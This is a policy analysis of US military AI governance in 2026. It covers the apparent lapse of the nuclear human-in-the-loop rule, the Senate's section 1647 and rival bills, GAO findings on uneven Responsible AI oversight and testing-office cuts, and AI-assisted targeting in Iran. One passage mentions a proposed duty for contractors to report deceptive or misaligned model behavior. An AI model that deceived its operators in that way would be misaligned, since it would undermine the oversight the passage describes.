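When Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, he apparently ended the rule in its framework that a human must stay in the loop for nuclear decisions. A presidential memorandum binds agencies only until a president revokes or replaces it, which takes one signature. A Pentagon directive is harder to change because officials have to draft and clear a new text, but the secretary can revise it and the deputy secretary can waive parts of it. A statute binds both the president and the Pentagon until Congress repeals it, which takes majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

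Even a statute could be hard to enforce, because a president could argue that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to fight a war, and hardly anyone would be in a position to sue over a classified nuclear procedure. But an official who ignores a statute breaks the law, unlike one who ignores a rescinded memorandum.

### Where the nuclear rule is written down

| Text | Legal form | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
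|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Pentagon policy statement | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Not rescinded by NSPM-11, but describes the Biden administration's policy |
| Framework issued with NSM-25, 2024 | Presidential policy | The same | Apparently rescinded on June 5, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Statute, as a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | In force |
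| Senate committee bill for fiscal 2027 | Proposed statute | A ban on using AI for the decision to launch or detonate | Apparently not yet law |

The fiscal 2025 provision is the only one of these that is law. Congress passed it in December 2024 as part of the annual defense authorization act, which sets Pentagon policy and authorizes military spending. It establishes a US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The provision guides officials more than it restrains them, because a statement of policy usually creates no duty that a court would enforce.

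The principle in the 2025 act also covers less than the rule that lapsed, which applied to *informing* the president as well as to carrying out an order. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If software did Petrov's job and passed its assessment straight to the president, a person would still decide whether to launch and people would still carry out the order, so the principle would be satisfied. But the president would have only minutes to notice any mistake the software made.

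The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive such act on AI to date. It apparently did not turn the policy of human control over nuclear weapons into a ban, since the Senate Armed Services Committee set out to write one six months later.

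Earlier acts also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons. Under the fiscal 2024 act, it must tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so they should know if Hegseth has signed a new directive without publishing it. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Since 2025 officials have offered general assurances. In June an unnamed official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". A nuclear launch is presumably such a decision, but the official's statement did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither that statement nor the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is legally binding. There is no public sign that the administration wants to automate a launch, and a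 president has little reason to give up the power to order one. The gap in the law matters more for warning systems, where handing work to software would look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

### The Senate committee's text

On June 10, 2026, the committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill by 18 votes to 9. The bill's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules are in section 1647, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

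The section begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. Other parts of the bill direct the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", as Breaking Defense reported, and create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The senators therefore wrote conditions for rapid adoption without disputing the goal.

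Even so, if the conditions became law, the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth set up in January could no longer waive any review or test they required, because it can waive only "non-statutory requirements". Any new version of Directive 3000.09 would also have to comply with the conditions.

The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to define it. An autonomous weapon is Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These are levels of danger, which help determine how much testing a weapon needs but not what its commander must know or decide before using it.

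The rules on intervention are more concrete. Commanders or operators must be able to stop a weapon's use of force "at all stages during mission execution", and must have a way to take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the system. An operator with that power could break off an exchange of fire between two sides' machines. But the requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". An uncrewed jet might be designed to hunt bombers without a radio link. Its maker could argue that intervention is not appropriate to that design, and the jet could then keep attacking after a ceasefire.

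The Arms Control Association says the bill codifies the existing senior review, but the bill also changes who decides. At both stages, the directive requires approval from the under secretary for policy, whose job includes considering how other governments will react. The bill gives the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, or to someone else Hegseth designates, after consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The research and engineering office, which is responsible for speed, could therefore approve weapons on its own.

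In other respects the review would be stricter. It would come before prototyping, early enough to cover some Swarm Forge drones that the directive's first approval may not cover. Approvals would expire after three years, and weapons approved under the old process would need new approval. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to ensure that systems work against adaptive adversaries.

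The bill also covers software that helps validate targets or supports the decision to attack them, which the directive mostly leaves out. But the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that validates targets for an officer could fit that description. The bill also keeps the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the new review does not cover how an enemy's systems might respond.

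A central repository would collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behavior and near misses, including cases in which a system chose a target its commander did not intend, even if it never fired. It is modeled on aviation safety reporting, which lets investigators find a fault before it causes a crash. Operators could raise concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The repository would provide a count of errors, which Hegseth's January memo did not require. It would not be public, but Congress would receive an annual report on how the Pentagon was carrying out the section.

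A clause near the end could undo much of this, because it provides that nothing in the section prevents "the rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a national security crisis, conflict or war. Pentagon lawyers could use it to justify skipping the reviews when accidental escalation is most likely. The clause also describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but it sets no end date, so the rules would stay until Congress removed them.

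### What the bill would ban

Under the proposed nuclear ban, the Pentagon could not use AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allowed it. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The new ban would be much firmer than the 2025 statement of policy, but it would cover only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon. The Pentagon could still use software to choose nuclear targets or to inform a president that an attack was under way.

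Two further bans in the bill resemble the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop, but both are weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the first would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track or target people in the United States. However, the text exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it mostly prohibits surveillance that is already illegal. The second would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the Pentagon already claims to meet.

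Unlike NSPM-11, the bill would set deadlines for reporting AI risks. Companies with large AI contracts would have 72 hours to report acute national security risks, including deceptive behavior by a model or signs that it is misaligned, and the Pentagon would have a week to tell Congress. The Pentagon would still decide whether to stop using the model.

### Gallego's letter and the rival bills

Two days after the committee's vote, Senator Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the revision of Directive 3000.09 and asked for answers by June 26. His argument was mostly military. US forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and a drone that killed an ally's civilians could lead that ally to withdraw both. An enemy might therefore trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, whether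 it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. This argument is useful with officials who care most about winning, because it treats reliability as part of military strength.

Gallego raised escalation with NOTUS, though the letter does not mention it. He said that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war". NOTUS reported the following week that he had received no reply to the letter. Republican Senator Mike Rounds argued for flexibility, warning that any policy could be outdated within six months and had to account for adversaries' new weapons. Horowitz thought it would still be useful for Congress to write into law that humans decide whether to use force.

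Several Democrats had introduced their own bills. The strictest on weapons is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would ban autonomous weapons except in a few uses, such as supervised defense of bases and crewed platforms against sudden attacks. The Navy could probably keep its Phalanx gun, but the bill would ban a jet that hunts bombers on its own. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to give written approval for the most consequential uses of AI, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each type.

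Gillibrand would also bar AI from selecting nuclear targets and from executing a launch. The committee's text includes neither ban. Her text is inconsistent on target selection, however. It lists this among the uses that officials may approve after testing, but a later section prohibits it outright.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would permit autonomous weapons, but an uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that a person had already selected. The selection would have to be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than any tank of a certain model. The jet could finish an attack on a flight of bombers its operator had chosen, but could not look for others. This addresses the ceasefire problem better than the committee's text does, but it would make some weapons far less useful under jamming.

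Schiff would also keep the three-official review before development and hold one commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. That commander could be a general who has never seen the weapon, because the role falls to the highest-ranking officer with authority over it.

The committee adopted substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Like the directive, the text of Kelly's amendment allows weapons that attack without a further human decision. Small Wars Journal therefore overstated its effect when it reported that the amendment would codify the directive and block the removal of people from the "kill chain". Kelly voted against the defense bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost. Senator Elissa Slotkin offered a separate proposal. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less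 specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

### The bill's progress, and the new Congress

The House Armed Services Committee approved the House version of the bill by 44 to 12, but on June 30 the full House rejected the rules for debating it, 198 to 224, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Those rules would have attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed the defense bill in July by 216 to 212, largely on party lines.

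The House committee's Democrats, in their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, praised the bill for helping the services "innovate and field capabilities faster" while preserving oversight. One package of technology amendments, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, consists mostly of requests for reports and briefings, which can expose problems but do not restrict the use of a weapon. One amendment would have the Chief Digital and AI Office explain how it gathers feedback from staff who use AI.

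On July 14, the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to take up the bill, with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). In October, groups were still trying to influence the final act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the leaders of both armed services committees, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged them to include strong limits on military AI.

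The act does not appear to have become law by early December. That is late but not unusual, since the president signed the previous year's act on December 18. Section 1647 has no legal force until the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it. If that does not happen before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill expires, along with Gillibrand's, Schiff's and the others.

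Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the two armed services committees, would normally become chairmen. They could then decide what goes into the first drafts of the next defense bill, hold hearings on Directive 3000.09 and seek subpoenas if the Pentagon ignored questions like Gallego's. They could also revive the ban on AI in nuclear targeting or return the under secretary for policy to the weapons review.

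The president can veto the final bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 act, but that bill had broad bipartisan support, which the fiscal 2027 bill lacked in the House. Reed helped write the text directing the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so the new majority seems more likely to add conditions to rapid adoption than to oppose it.

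## Autumn 2026: testing, oversight and use in practice

The Senate committee's bill would give new duties to the Pentagon's independent weapons testers. When the committee approved it in June 2026, those testers already had more work than they could handle, because Hegseth had cut most of their office's staff a year earlier. In a report that month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the effects of the cuts. In October it published a second report, on whether AI projects were following the Pentagon's guidelines.

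### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" guidance. The guidance is based on the five ethical principles of 2020. A May 2021 memo from a deputy secretary added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Among other things, the tenets call for oversight across the Pentagon, verification and "real-time monitoring", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

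The tenets have less authority than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that they come from "a memo" and not "a department instruction", though people building AI tools understood them to be important. A program can depart from a tenet without breaking a rule. GAO's findings are not evidence that any weapon skipped the directive's senior review.

GAO selected ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true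 number was probably higher.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.
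- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The answer about requirements matters most for a weapon, because testers grade a system against its requirements, the formal list of what it must do. If no requirement calls for a way to shut the system down, testers have little basis for failing it for lacking one. The answers about risk are harder to interpret. Finding risks is a normal part of development, so the four offices that had found none may be more worrying than the six that had, but Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

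The survey closed on August 14, 2025, five months before the January 2026 strategy memo. It shows that officials were following the tenets unevenly before Hegseth began ranking projects by speed, but it cannot show whether the memo made them less careful.

Some obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where staff do much of the work on targeting. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The "any lawful use" clause does not require suppliers to explain how their models work, so it does not solve that problem.

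Officials were supposed to share such problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, a gap that began before Trump took office. They blamed competing work, including other safeguards such as a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into difficulties the council could have helped with.

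By February 2026, the division that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon was restructuring its parent office, the Chief Digital and AI Office. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing and give the council a charter that defines its responsibilities and sets a meeting schedule. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar problems. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email. By October 22 it had carried out neither, a GAO representative told NPR. Even if the Pentagon carried out both, a program could still ignore the tenets.

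### Cuts to the operational testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after weapons issued to troops, such as the M16 rifle, failed in combat. The office oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and assesses whether they are ready for combat before mass production. It reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress, so it is independent of Emil Michael, who is responsible for the speed of AI adoption.

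For example, the maker of a swarm designed to search a valley for one model of tank can show that the software recognizes the tank in thousands of images. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers would launch the swarm against an opposing force that jams its radio links, sets out decoys and hides tractors under camouflage nets. The testing office would judge whether the trial was realistic enough and report what went wrong, even if the program manager disagreed. Directive 3000.09's requirement for realistic testing depends on this work.

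On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. He called some of the office's functions "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory" and said they slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

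GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor that managed it stopped work. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in one year, although some of the programs removed had finished testing, merged with others or ended.

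Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This gap is especially serious for autonomous weapons because jamming can cut the radio link to a weapon. Losing that link is the main reason to let a weapon act alone, but it also means nobody can correct it. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. According to GAO, the section for land and expeditionary warfare had 19 posts before the cut and five in January 2026, while the cyber section fell from ten to five and then recovered to nine.

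A faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, might also let new autonomous weapons, such as swarms, reach combat units without the testing office examining them. The route lets the services skip some of the traditional acquisition steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts of this kind, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid the operational tests that the law requires for major programs.

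In 2026 the office also faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, in which Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In a letter to Hegseth published in August (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the Pentagon was already failing to meet this requirement. Skepticism extended beyond Democrats. The joint House-Senate spending agreement for fiscal 2026 proposed $336 million for Pentagon testing, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax. Negotiators also formally expressed concern about the staff cuts.

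Hegseth has a coherent argument for taking such risks. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If troops have no defense against drones, an imperfect jammer now may save more lives than a better one in three years. The old testing system also needed reform. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies often failed to involve testers early, when engineers can fix problems cheaply.

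A fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk as soon as troops use the weapon. Removing most of the independent testers also conflicts with the aim of involving them earlier. So far the evidence concerns risk only, since GAO did not confirm any case in which a weapon reached troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed, though a smaller office is also less likely to find such faults.

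The public is also less likely to learn of a weapon's faults. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security (POGO, 2026). The reports were already unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version each year. An enemy could certainly learn something from a list of a weapon's faults, but removing the links gave little protection against a foreign intelligence service, because the files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO, a watchdog group, has posted copies.

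### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he said in his speech that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The command is meant to "fuse procurement with operations", so that troops, engineers and companies can change a weapon quickly as the fighting changes. Frontline units would get more money and make more of the decisions.

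A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of uncrewed systems for special forces. Both report directly to Hegseth. Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Components normally supply a joint command with their service's people and equipment.

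West and Strasiser set out the timetable in a one-page memo on November 30, which Vincent obtained and reported on December 2:

- By December 4, 2026, they would send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, they would confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and its other "service-like authorities".
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon would send Trump its choice of commander.
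- By October 1, 2027, the command would begin operating.

The talks with Congress are due just before Democrats take control of both chambers, so the new majority will probably decide which of these powers to write into law.

The command's approved mission is to lead the Pentagon "in autonomous warfare" by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. It does not include approving autonomous weapons or setting rules for their use. Nothing public suggests that the command would replace the senior officials who review such weapons under Directive 3000.09, or that its commander would join them. The command could still affect the review, however. A design that changes every few weeks may need repeated testing and sometimes a new approval, and a four-star officer responsible for rapid adaptation would have good reason to argue for fewer tests and approvals.

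Hegseth has not publicly settled whether the command would use its weapons in battle or supply them to the regional commands that fight wars. This matters because much of the human judgment that the directive requires comes before launch. In a crisis near Taiwan, the head of Indo-Pacific Command would know which Chinese ships were on a routine patrol and whether the two governments were negotiating, while the head of the new command would know more about how the drones behave when jammed. A safe decision to launch needs both kinds of knowledge, and the published plans do not specify who would make it.

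Special Operations Command buys some of its own equipment and must submit autonomous weapons for review, so it is a partial precedent if the new command buys its own weapons. The published timetable does not mention the same review requirement for the new command.

### AI targeting in the campaign against Iran

The official figures on AI in the 2026 campaign come from Cameron Stanley, who testified in May that Maven and the War Data Platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting times from days to seconds.

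The word "helped" could cover many different uses of Maven. GAO describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity. An analyst might use it to find a missile launcher nobody had noticed, or only to display one that officers had already chosen as a target months before the war. Stanley's total doesn't distinguish between these uses. The "seconds" probably cover only one step, such as matching a target with an available aircraft.

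NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. This is the main figure from the press, but it does not by itself show whether people checked the targets properly. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers each working one eight-hour shift, and a large headquarters could provide that many. Officers may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. Judging the checks requires knowing how long officers actually spent, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected a target, and the public figures do not appear to include any of this.

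Officials have given assurances about the human role but little detail, and the "always in the loop" statement to NOTUS does not specify whether a person approves each target. Still, official and press accounts both describe software that supports people's decisions, and neither describes a US weapon that chose its own targets in Iran.

The most serious disputed incident is the mistaken strike on a girls' school. NOTUS reported that outdated data was the likely cause, which does not establish that Maven or Claude picked the school. An officer working by hand could have made the same mistake with the same data. But faster processing could have contributed even if the software worked as designed, because when a target moves through the system in hours, people have less time to ask for a recent photograph. To tell whether it did, investigators would need to know when the data was last updated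 and who looked at it before the strike.

### Which of these facts bear on escalation

The school strike is mainly evidence about civilian harm. It happened during an existing war, and there is no sign that it started a new one. Such a mistake could still widen a war by prompting retaliation or bringing in another country, but that danger exists with or without AI.

Stanley's figures are only indirect evidence about escalation. They show that AI can help a military attack much faster in a war its government has chosen to fight, but not how two rivals' automated forces would react to each other in a crisis that neither wanted to become a war. The 1,000 attacks in the first day are more relevant, because a campaign that opens on that scale gives leaders on both sides little time to stop after a few strikes. However, presidents and generals planned large opening attacks long before AI, and the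 reports do not establish how many fewer attacks there would have been that day without it.

GAO's two reports are mostly about reliability, but two of their findings also bear on escalation. If nobody monitors a system after deployment, people are unlikely to notice in time that it has started an exchange of fire. And if testers know too little about electronic warfare, they may not discover that a jammed drone can misidentify a patrol as an attack. Either failure could lead to the mistaken first shot in a flash war. Even a fully staffed testing office would catch only part of the problem, because its job is to find out whether an American weapon works, and a weapon that works well can still provoke the other side.

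The Autonomous Warfare Command could affect escalation more than any of these, depending on decisions that Hegseth and Congress have yet to make. If it only buys drones and trains their operators, it will mainly affect how many drones the United States has and how well they work. If its commander can also send drones into a crisis, Congress will need to ask how that officer would coordinate with the regional commander and who could order the drones to stop.

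## What was dropped and what was kept: comparing the documents

A word count of eight US policy documents, four from before January 2025 and four from after, gives mixed evidence that policy has turned away from caution about escalation. The earlier documents contained hardly any warnings that military AI could escalate a conflict, so there were few to drop. The newer documents rarely use terms for accidents and human judgment, and often use terms for speed.

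### The word count

The count covers the body of each text, including headings and definitions but not contents pages, acronym lists, page headers, notes or references. It includes every use of a term, whatever the meaning:

- "Escalation" covers any word built on "escalat-", including "de-escalation".
- "Stability" includes "stable" and "stabilize", and "unintended" includes "unintentional".
- "Human judgment or oversight" covers only those two phrases.
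- "Testing" covers any word beginning with "test".
- "Speed or accelerate" covers any word beginning with "speed" or "accelerat-".
- "Race" and "dominance" cover only those nouns.

For the AI Action Plan, the count covers the three pillars of recommendations. It leaves out the title, "Winning the Race", and the introduction.

Five texts have full counts, and Directive 3000.09 is the only earlier text among them. For the other three texts, "used" means the term is known to occur, and a dash means there is no count.

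| Text | Escalation | Stability | Unintended | Human judgment or oversight | Testing | Speed or accelerate | Race | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | 0 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption strategy (November 2023) | – | used | – | – | used | used | – | – |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | none in its ten measures | – | used | – | used | – | – | – |
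| NSM-25 (October 2024) | – | used | – | used | used | used | – | – |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| January 2026 strategy memo | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| National Defense Strategy (January 2026) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The Department of War memo of January 2026 uses "escalate" twice, both times to mean passing a problem to a superior. The first column is therefore misleading when it appears to show more about escalation after 2025 than before. In the memo, when an office refuses a request for data, the under secretary for research must fix the problem "or escalate to the Deputy Secretary", and the Barrier Removal Board may "escalate blockers for immediate resolution".

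The word "human" occurs once in the memo, in the phrase "human flourishing", which Hegseth quoted from Trump's executive order of January 2025. "Test" occurs twice, once to describe what Swarm Forge will do with new ways of fighting and once in the list of activities that need freeing from "blockers". Words for speed occur 27 times, an average of more than four per page.

Several other entries are also about something else. In the White House plan, "escalating" describes demand for electricity, and all four words for stability refer to the power grid. In NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that competitors neglect it, and "unintentional" refers to faults and lost data.

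The remaining three uses, in the National Defense Strategy, concern conflict but not AI. None of the five fully counted texts contains an escalation hedge, meaning a passage that warns that military AI could unintentionally start or widen a conflict, or that sets a limit for that reason. The closest Biden-era equivalent is the ban on removing humans from nuclear launch decisions, which has apparently lapsed. Its apparent loss matters, but it was a single rule rather than a body of warnings.

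The documents differ much more clearly in their language about accidents. The Department of Defense directive uses "unintended" 18 times, and 11 of those uses refer to "unintended engagements", or force used against the wrong people or things. The four newer texts use the word once between them. The directive also refers to human judgment five times and uses the abbreviation "T&E" (test and evaluation) about 25 times, in addition to the 18 words for testing. The directive is still in force, so these terms remain in policy, but officials seldom repeated them in the documents that set new priorities.

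### AI in the 2026 National Defense Strategy

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) is dated January 23, two weeks after Hegseth's AI memo. It sets four priorities for the whole Pentagon: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more and expanding the defense industry. It mentions AI once, among the technologies that will help American industry produce more weapons.

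Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, objected to how little the new strategy covers technology. In DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026), she pointed out that it mentions AI only "for factories, not warfighting", and omits hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and directed energy. The word "technology" occurs once. The 2018 strategy, from Trump's first term, referred to technology in some form more than 20 times, and the 2022 strategy more than 70 times.

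Pettyjohn worries that the strategy, which is supposed to guide investment, amounts to a bet on outproducing China instead of outthinking it. She considers that a losing bet because China has more shipyards, more factories and a larger industrial workforce. Her point about production is serious, but the near-absence of AI from the strategy is weak evidence that the Pentagon had lost interest, since Hegseth had just published a separate strategy devoted to AI. Judging his priorities by word counts in only one document would be misleading, because he would seem indifferent to AI in the defense strategy and concerned with little besides speed in the memo.

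The defense strategy also contains the clearest language about avoiding a war with China in any of the eight texts. The Pentagon plans to open "a wider range of military-to-military communications" with Chinese forces. The talks will focus on strategic stability (a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first), keeping forces out of each other's way, and de-escalation. A separate passage commits the Pentagon to "escalation management" in nuclear policy. Neither passage mentions AI, autonomous weapons or machine speed.

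Hegseth signed both the AI memo and the defense strategy. The memo uses "dominance" five times and describes an "AI arms race", while the strategy's stated goal "is not to dominate China". These positions are compatible, since a country can lead its rivals in a technology without dominating them, but Chinese planners who read both documents have to decide which better reflects American intentions.

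Both documents contain almost the same slogan about replacing utopian idealism with hard-nosed realism. The strategy uses it to sum up a foreign policy of limited aims, while the memo uses it as the heading for Hegseth's rejection of suppliers' restrictions on AI. Neither document discusses how these two policies might affect each other, for instance whether faster automation might make de-escalation harder.

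### What the count can't show

The largest difference in the table, in the use of "unintended", arises because the documents are of different kinds. Directive 3000.09 sets rules for engineers and reviewers, and its stated purpose is to prevent failures, so it often uses words about failure, whereas a strategy memo sets priorities for managers.

The 2023 and 2026 AI strategies make a fairer comparison. The 2023 strategy also stressed speed, and its subtitle was "Accelerating Decision Advantage". The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) quotes an official on integrating AI "responsibly and at speed", and Industrial Cyber's *New DOD Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy* reports that the strategy's approach gave priority to "speed of delivery, continuous learning, and responsible development". The 2026 memo uses "responsible" twice, once in the heading that redefines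 "Responsible AI" and once in a sentence about which official is responsible for new warfighting concepts. Both strategies call for speed, but Hegseth's memo does not pair it with responsibility the way officials regularly did in 2023. This difference is better evidence of a change than any single number in the table.

Word counts measure what officials chose to emphasize, which can differ a lot from what they do. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* measured how much of each recent defense strategy went to each subject. Homeland and hemispheric security gained a great deal of space in 2026. Yet troops on homeland missions made up less than 1% of the available force, and CSIS concluded that these missions do not appear to be driving the military's size or structure. Similarly, at the time of the 2022 strategy, officials described climate change as potentially catastrophic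 but asked for a relatively modest $3 billion to $5 billion a year to deal with it.

Some of the relevant text is also classified. The January memo has a classified annex, as NSM-25 did, and Trump promised one for NSPM-11. Congress requires a classified defense strategy because it found the public versions unclear about trade-offs and hoped a classified one would be more candid. The public versions have shrunk accordingly, from an average of 86 pages for the old four-yearly reviews to 18 for the summaries that replaced them. CSIS could not tell whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy exists. If the Pentagon has rules on how AI should behave in a crisis with China, a classified annex is a likely place for them.

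Omitting an old rule from a new document does not repeal it. Program managers must still follow Directive 3000.09, even though the January memo does not mention it. The phrase "human oversight" in NSPM-11 also shows that a document can mention something without making it a rule.

### Rupture or continuity?

Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal called NSPM-11 a "decisive shift" that discarded several layers of pre-deployment review, but noted that the language on human accountability and civil liberties survived. Defense One declared ethics "out" in its headline on the January memo. The best case for a decisive shift includes officials' actions as well as their words. Hegseth tied funding and rankings to adoption and cut most of the staff who independently test weapons, and Trump rescinded the rules for high-impact AI.

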